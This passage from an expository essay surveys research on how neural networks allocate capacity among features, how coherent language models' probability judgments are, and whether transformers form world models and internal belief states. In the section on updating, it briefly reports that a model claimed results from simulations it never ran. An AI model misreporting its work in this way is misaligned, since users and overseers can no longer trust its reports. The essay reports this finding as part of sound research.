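When the loss is lowest, all features with capacity strictly between 0 and 1 have the same marginal return. A feature with capacity 1 may have a higher marginal return, and a feature with capacity 0 may have a lower one. These two cases are corners like those of the two farmers, where the allocation only puts a limit on a feature's importance.

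Scherlis and colleagues exactly solve a model in which a network has to compute a weighted sum of its squared input features, with each feature weighted by its importance. Whether features share neurons depends on their kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is either zero or plus or minus a fixed amount, with both signs equally likely, kurtosis is 1 divided by the probability that the feature is non-zero.

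Suppose there are six such features and three neurons, and each feature is non-zero one time in 13. Five features have an importance of 1. According to the model's formulas, the sixth gets no capacity if its importance is below 0.25, half a dimension if it is 1, and a whole dimension if it is above 2. If its importance is between 0.25 and 2, an observer could work out that importance from the feature's capacity.

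If the features are non-zero more than a third of the time, kurtosis is below 3 and capacity has increasing returns. The best network then gives the three most important features one dimension each and drops the rest. An observer can tell which features matter most, but not by how much.

The networks that Scherlis and colleagues trained followed the general shape of the predicted pattern, including with other types of neuron. A later toy model, in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), is also evidence for premise (1). Its loss falls as the features' frequencies become more unequal, because the representation adapts to the difference.

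### Evidence from language models

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested a quantitative prediction of efficient allocation. They trained language models on web pages mixed with invented biographies, then checked whether the models could recall details such as a person's birth date.

In their theory, each unit of capacity used for biographies reduces the loss by the same amount until the model has learned them all, while each additional unit used for web text reduces it by less than the one before. An efficient model therefore uses all its capacity for web text until another unit would reduce the loss no more there than it would for biographies. A model too small to reach that point learns no biographies.

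The experiments showed such jumps. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the training text or less, but about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. More training didn't remove the threshold. With biographies at 20%, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

The theory also implies that a model may learn more from fewer facts, because each one then appears more often. When Gu and colleagues deleted half of the biographies without reducing biographies' share of the text, accuracy rose from near zero to 37%.

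They also predicted how common a fact must be for a model of a given size to learn it. They used the rate at which larger models improve on web text to calculate that a model ten times as large should learn facts about 19 times as rare. The measured figure was about 14. Because the prediction came from a separate measurement, this is fairly good evidence that training allocates capacity roughly where it reduces the loss most. But the experiment only tests whether a fact gets any capacity, not whether returns are equal throughout a network.

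Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied existing models with up to 30 billion parameters in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They counted the neurons in one model that respond to the same inputs as a neuron in another, independently trained model. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

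Dravid and colleagues explain this with a capacity model like that of Scherlis and colleagues. In their model, the most important features get neurons nearly to themselves, which makes them easy to match, and the others share neurons in ways that differ between networks. The trend fits this explanation, but Dravid and colleagues assumed how importance is distributed among features and did not measure marginal returns.

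### Where training stops

Gradient descent at best reaches a stationary point, where no small change in any parameter affects the overall loss to a first approximation. In the pond example, this means that for every parameter

0.8 × (change in dry-season loss) + 0.2 × (change in wet-season loss) = 0.

So any parameter that affects the two losses trades them at the same rate, 4 units of wet-season loss for 1 of dry-season loss. This is true at every stationary point, however high the loss. A network can therefore trade losses at a consistent rate without being efficient, and that rate just reflects the weights the trainer put into the loss.

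Equal returns to capacity are harder to reach because reassigning a neuron from one season to the other may require large, coordinated changes to many parameters, and the loss may rise before it falls. Gradient descent can then get stuck, like traders who can trade only in pairs when any improvement requires a three-way exchange.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give an example using mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router sends each input to one or more of several subnetworks, called experts. They trained three such networks, each with three one-neuron experts, to reproduce two features, varying only the starting parameters. One network sent every input to the same expert and ended with a loss of 0.08. Another sent some inputs to a second expert and reached 0.04. The third used all three experts and reached 0.025.

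In larger networks, the starting parameters also affected which features were represented cleanly. When the router initially assigned each expert a random set of features, each expert cleanly represented only the most important features in its own set. How well a feature was represented could therefore depend on which others started in the same expert. To map how importance affects allocation, Chaudhari and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. Their maps therefore show what training can achieve, which may be better than what a single run usually achieves.

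The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly distinguishes the best allocation from the one training produces. It describes experiments by Sharma and colleagues on small networks that must remember features for a set number of steps. Depending on the setting, only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks had the arrangements the researchers analysed.

In his post on selection theorems, johnswentworth argues that selection favours "broad" optima, where small changes to the parameters do little harm. Neither evolution nor gradient descent is likely to find a design, however good, if everything near it performs badly. He expects the most important selection theorems to be about broad and robust optima rather than the best possible ones. A proof that assumes exact efficiency therefore relies on a condition that he doesn't expect selection to meet.

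### Lumps, sharing and slack

Even a network with the lowest possible loss may not have equal marginal returns, because capacity can come in lumps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a task with a low weight sometimes had only two or four neurons, so the ratio between the tasks moved in jumps. Scherlis and colleagues also examined a model from the AI company Anthropic in which a network must reproduce its inputs. Over a wide range of importances, a feature's capacity stayed close to one half, presumably because features had paired up in opposite directions. A feature could become more important without getting more capacity, so an observer could infer only a range of importances from its capacity.

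Tasks can also share parameters. Suppose both seasons' predictions depend on the same neurons for reading a thermometer. Efficiency then requires only that the combined return to these neurons equal the return to capacity elsewhere. Dry seasons could provide nine tenths of that return or one tenth, so the observer can't assign the neurons to one task and apply the rule. In the exactly solved model, the loss can be written as a sum with one term for each feature, given the features' capacities and the lengths of their vectors. Scherlis and colleagues call this surprising, and the loss need not separate this way in a network whose later layers build on earlier ones.

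Capacity may not always be scarce. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting parameters can place several features on one neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there. Additional capacity has no value in such a network, and the allocation reflects the random starting parameters, so the shared neurons are not a sign of scarcity.

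The training objective also affects how efficiently networks use their capacity. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks on the same data with different amounts of weight decay, a rule that shrinks the parameters at every training step. With strong weight decay, the networks represented only the most frequent features. With weak or negative weight decay, networks of the same size represented nearly all the features in the same space and had lower losses. Strong weight decay had therefore made networks drop features that they could have represented to reduce their loss.

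Large language models seem to share space in this way. Liu and colleagues found that across four families of models, the part of the loss that depends on size falls roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Their toy networks had an exponent near 1 when most features shared space. But as the survey notes, the analysis covers only the last layer of each model and treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as one feature.

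The choice of loss function can greatly change how a network allocates its capacity. The survey describes an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to process 100 features. With squared error as the loss, the network processed only half of the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, it processed all of them about equally well, using five to seven neurons per feature and ten to twelve features per neuron. An observer who inferred how often features occurred from the first network's allocation would have concluded that half of them hardly ever did.

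### From prices to a world model

If training did equalise returns, an observer who knew the stakes could recover the frequencies of 80% and 20%, but these describe the training data. Given a report that it has been raining for a month, the network may treat a wet season as nearly certain. Its neurons are still divided 20 to 10, because the division was fixed when training ended. The division therefore can't be the network's belief about the present season.

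The prices also carry no information about the network's answers. Suppose someone trained a second network on the same data with every answer reversed. The tasks would be just as frequent and difficult, so the efficient allocation and its prices would be the same, but the second network would predict sugar wherever the first predicted none. Likewise, whether a model learned a birth date from the biographies depended on how often the date appeared, and the dates were all invented.

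The coherence of the prices doesn't mean much either, since we could also rescale the colony's prices for enzyme and slime to add up to 1. A coherent world model would need answers that fit together. For example, the network's probabilities for a dry season and a wet one would have to add up to 1 however someone words the question.

Efficient allocation can even favour incoherence. In the pond example, adding neurons for either season reduces the overall loss at a rate of about 0.2 per neuron. Suppose that 1% of the training data consisted of oddly worded questions, and that the network could use one neuron to make its answers to them consistent with its other answers. If this reduced the loss on those questions by 10, the overall loss would fall by only 0.1, so an efficient network would use the neuron elsewhere and leave the contradiction in place. If the same questions made up 5% of the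 data, the overall loss would fall by 0.5, and an efficient network would use the neuron to remove the contradiction.

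## How coherent the beliefs of trained models are

Measurement is needed to find out how many such contradictions real networks contain. Researchers have asked models for probabilities and checked whether the answers follow the rules of probability, tested whether a model's behaviour on different tasks fits a single account of the world, and looked for a posterior in a network's internal activity. A network can pass one of these tests and fail another.

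### Probabilities in answers and bets

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, all from 2023. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For each pair they asked separately for the probability of A, of B, of both, of either and so on, and combined the answers into sums that ought to be zero. One of them was

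P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

Sums with more positive than negative terms tended to come out above zero, as they do with people's answers. This would happen if something pulled every answer towards one half. Suppose a model has coherent probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% for these three events, but multiplies each by 0.8 and adds 10 percentage points, so that it reports 26%, 34% and 50%. If it bought the first two tickets and sold the third at those prices, it would lose 0.10 whatever happened.

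Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models, like people, in effect judge probabilities by combining a few samples from a coherent probability with a prior centred on one half. If so, a model could give incoherent answers even if its beliefs were coherent. The larger models were more coherent, but none was fully so.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models a harder test. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and gives a 60% chance that the source is careful. It also gives the source's latest claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50% chance if it is careless. Its overall probability for the claim should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so that the model could not adjust one to fit another.

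GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The other five models had larger gaps, especially when a claim depended on several linked facts and the evidence was given only in words. On artificial questions that stated every probability and needed only a calculation, every model's average gap was close to zero, although DeepSeek V4-Pro was consistently off on a few of them.

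Potash also reworded some questions to separate unstable answers from inconsistent judgements. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly cancelled out across the wordings and Gemini's did not. Averaging answers over several wordings would therefore make GLM more consistent but leave Gemini inconsistent. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, partly because when two answers that should agree are far apart, at least one of them must be wrong.

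Testing only for exact coherence would hide these differences. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that at most 0.21% of the sets of probabilities it tested were exactly coherent, although small adjustments would usually have made the others coherent.

Coherence also depends on whether a model can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models from 2024 to 2026 to forecast real events. They tested three rules: equivalent descriptions of an event should get the same probability, the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives should add up to 1, and an event should be at least as probable as any narrower event it includes. When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the cases. When all the questions were in one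 conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in about 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in 1 of 30.

A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them by knowing the rules of probability, even if no single prior produced all the answers. Asking questions in separate conversations is therefore a better test of whether the network as a whole has one prior. However, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing a model within one role at a time, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its probabilities should agree across roles. The observer has to decide which agent the beliefs belong to, as with a colony whose parts disagree.

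### Updating on evidence

A Bayesian can't expect its own probability to drift in a known direction. If it gives a dry season a probability of 60%, and a forecast will change this to either 80% or 40%, it must consider the two changes equally likely. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Falck and colleagues that the language models of the time violated this condition, even with simple artificial data.

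Filbry and colleagues tested updating directly by giving models a prior over eight invented classes of protein, the probability of every experimental result for each class, and the results of up to six experiments. When the models had to answer immediately, their final probability for the true class was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. When they could write out their reasoning first, the recent models did much better, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program.

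In a version with no exact formula for the answer, Filbry and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program. This shows that such models can apply Bayes' rule to probabilities someone gives them, but it is weaker evidence about their own opinions because the experimenter supplied the prior.

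### Whether decisions match stated beliefs

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one number per case could account for everything a model did. They used 500 cases from each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 separate prompts, some for a probability and others for a decision.

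Several prompts described the same choice in different terms. For example, one might tell a model to act if the probability of disease was above one third, another might ask whether to act when a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third might offer a bet that would win 2 or lose 1. An agent that maximises expected payoff has a probability threshold of one third in all three cases.

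Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, and adding a second number per case did not noticeably improve them. A rule fitted to two of the three kinds of wording also predicted decisions under the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. Some seemed to rank cases consistently but use the wrong threshold. Such a model might rate an event 60% likely and still refuse a bet on it at 2 to 1.

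The inferred belief therefore predicts answers that were not used to infer it, as a useful implied prior should. But this is evidence only of as-if belief, and only for questions with two possible states.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tests whether a model's decisions use information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease but orders tests for only half of them. If the patients it tests turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, its choices depended on information that the 30% leaves out. The paper reports such gaps in medical tasks, but the gaps were small for the strongest models.

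The observer can apply their test without knowing how much the model values each outcome, but must assume that those values depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without that assumption, any behaviour would fit some set of values, as with the rock.

### A good navigator with a bad map

Coherent answers about single events don't show that a model has one consistent picture of its surroundings. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, form such a picture. The researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true world model was a street map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks.

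Both networks nearly always predicted a legal next turn, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. If they lead to different intersections, some continuation should be possible after only one of them.

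| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Score for treating the same place alike | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Score for telling different places apart (recall) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips when 10% of turns are random detours | 8% | 100% |
| Valid trips when 75% of turns are random detours | 0% | 74% |

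Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed above others. When the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors alone did not explain the impossible streets.

A simple game shows how a model with a poor map can still predict well. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that always assigns equal probability to all seven columns has no information about the board. Yet its predicted move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because no column is full in those positions. Detecting that the program lacks this information requires testing it many moves ahead.

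Training penalises an error only as often as the error occurs. Taxis that always take the shortest route seldom end up anywhere unexpected, so a network trained on their routes can learn separate rules of thumb for common trips without making them agree. Random walks reach each intersection in many ways, so if the network is trained on them, knowing which streets leave an intersection improves many different predictions, and a single map becomes more useful than a collection of rules.

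The results don't conflict with the theorems showing that a world model can be recovered from an agent's success at many goals, because a network that fails after a few detours doesn't meet the theorems' conditions.

### A good map with a bad sense of place

A network that produces bad routes may still contain a good map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity at least 90% of the time when the taxi was there. When they altered the activity to match a different intersection, the network usually chose the turn that would have been right from there, so it was using this information to choose turns.

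The network made mistakes mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores intersections in superposition, so they interfere with each other when the signal for the current position is weak. This happened mostly late in rides that were still far from their goal. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

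Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 of the pairs of routes that lead to the same place. The network identified the shared intersection correctly in every pair, including the 94 where it then treated the continuations differently. The 0.50 score in the table therefore understates how good its map is.

This defence does not extend to the network trained on shortest routes. That network had learned what those routes required, which was much less than a map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activity, although it did represent the direction of the destination.

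In the random-walk network, intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations, so confusing two of them often caused no immediate error. We would expect this if training preserves the distinctions that most affect the loss.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

A network that has learned how the world works should be able to use that knowledge for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

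They then trained it further on small artificial datasets, in which each answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, it should have made similar predictions for similar systems. Instead, it often made different predictions for similar systems and similar predictions for very different ones.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas did not include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

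The network could predict orbits without such a law because a planet's recent path contains most of the information needed to predict where it goes next. The force test is somewhat harsh, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which the network had little reason to encode since it has almost no effect on the orbit. But a network that had learned how the sun's pull varies should at least have predicted a force that weakens with distance.

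The result is specific to this network and its training, so it does not show that transformers can't learn mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers learn a Newtonian model if their design favours smooth changes in space and time and dependence on the recent past. The length of the path the network is given also affects which model it learns. It can use a long path to fit the shape of the whole orbit, as Kepler did, but with a short path it is more useful to calculate how the motion is changing.

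### What a belief state is

A third group of experiments looks for probabilities inside the network. Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats the pattern forever. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the pattern has to work out which step comes next. The observer's probabilities for the three steps are a belief state, a posterior over the hidden states of whatever produces the data.

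| Digits seen so far | Next step is the fixed 0 | Next step is the fixed 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The second row follows because the fixed 1 always produces a 1, while the random step does so half the time. A 1 is therefore twice as likely to have come from the fixed 1, and the random step comes after the fixed 1.

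The last two rows give the same forecast for the next digit but not for the one after it. After 0, 1, the digit after next is certainly 0. After 1, 0, it is 1 with probability 75%. A network that remembered only its forecast for the next digit could not distinguish these two cases, and would make worse predictions one step later. So training rewards keeping the whole belief state, even though it scores only the next prediction.

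Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) introduced this example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They looked for belief states in small transformers trained on hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The residual stream is a list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Shai and colleagues looked for a linear function that turns this list into the correct belief state.

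For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The linear function reproduced this fractal from the network's activity. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared, so the method alone had not produced it.

In another process, many belief states gave the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations matched the distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the distances between next-symbol forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next symbol.

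Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network calculates these posteriors by applying Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention, the operation that combines information from earlier symbols, performs a restricted form of Bayesian updating.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that influence each other. A trained transformer represented its beliefs about each process separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. This can save space, because separate beliefs about two three-state processes need only six probabilities, while beliefs about their combined states need nine.

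### Belief states in language models

These small networks saw only one kind of data during training. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied six openly available language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Without training the models further, they gave each one 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov processes, most of them newly designed. They could read the belief state from the model's activity near the end of the sequence, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

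High scores alone are weak evidence, because a linear function can often recover a few numbers from thousands of activations. Some scores stayed high even for sequences without the process's longer-range structure. The interventions are more persuasive. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the activity for one belief state with the activity for another, the model's predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. But a belief state includes a forecast of the next letter, and changing that part alone might have been enough to shift the predictions.

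The models' internal activity also contained information that their answers did not fully use. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters, but for most processes a better forecast could be read from its internal activity. As with the taxi network, an observer who saw only the answers would have underestimated what the model had computed.

Ordinary text is harder to test because nobody knows which hidden states produce it. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by generating text under the influence of a hidden variable with eight states and training a second network on it. That network's activity contained a noisier version of the ideal posterior. A control network that had seen the eight states just as often, but had not learned which tends to follow which, scored within about 0.08 R² of it. Most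 of the score therefore came from recognising the current state from the words rather than from knowing how the states change.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for similar structures in an ordinary language model, where none had been planted. It found several candidates, but prediction and intervention both supported interpreting only one of them as a belief. The others may have had a simpler explanation. For example, separate detectors for cold, mild and hot weather could form the corners of a triangle, which looks like a set of probabilities over three states even if the network never represents uncertainty about the weather.
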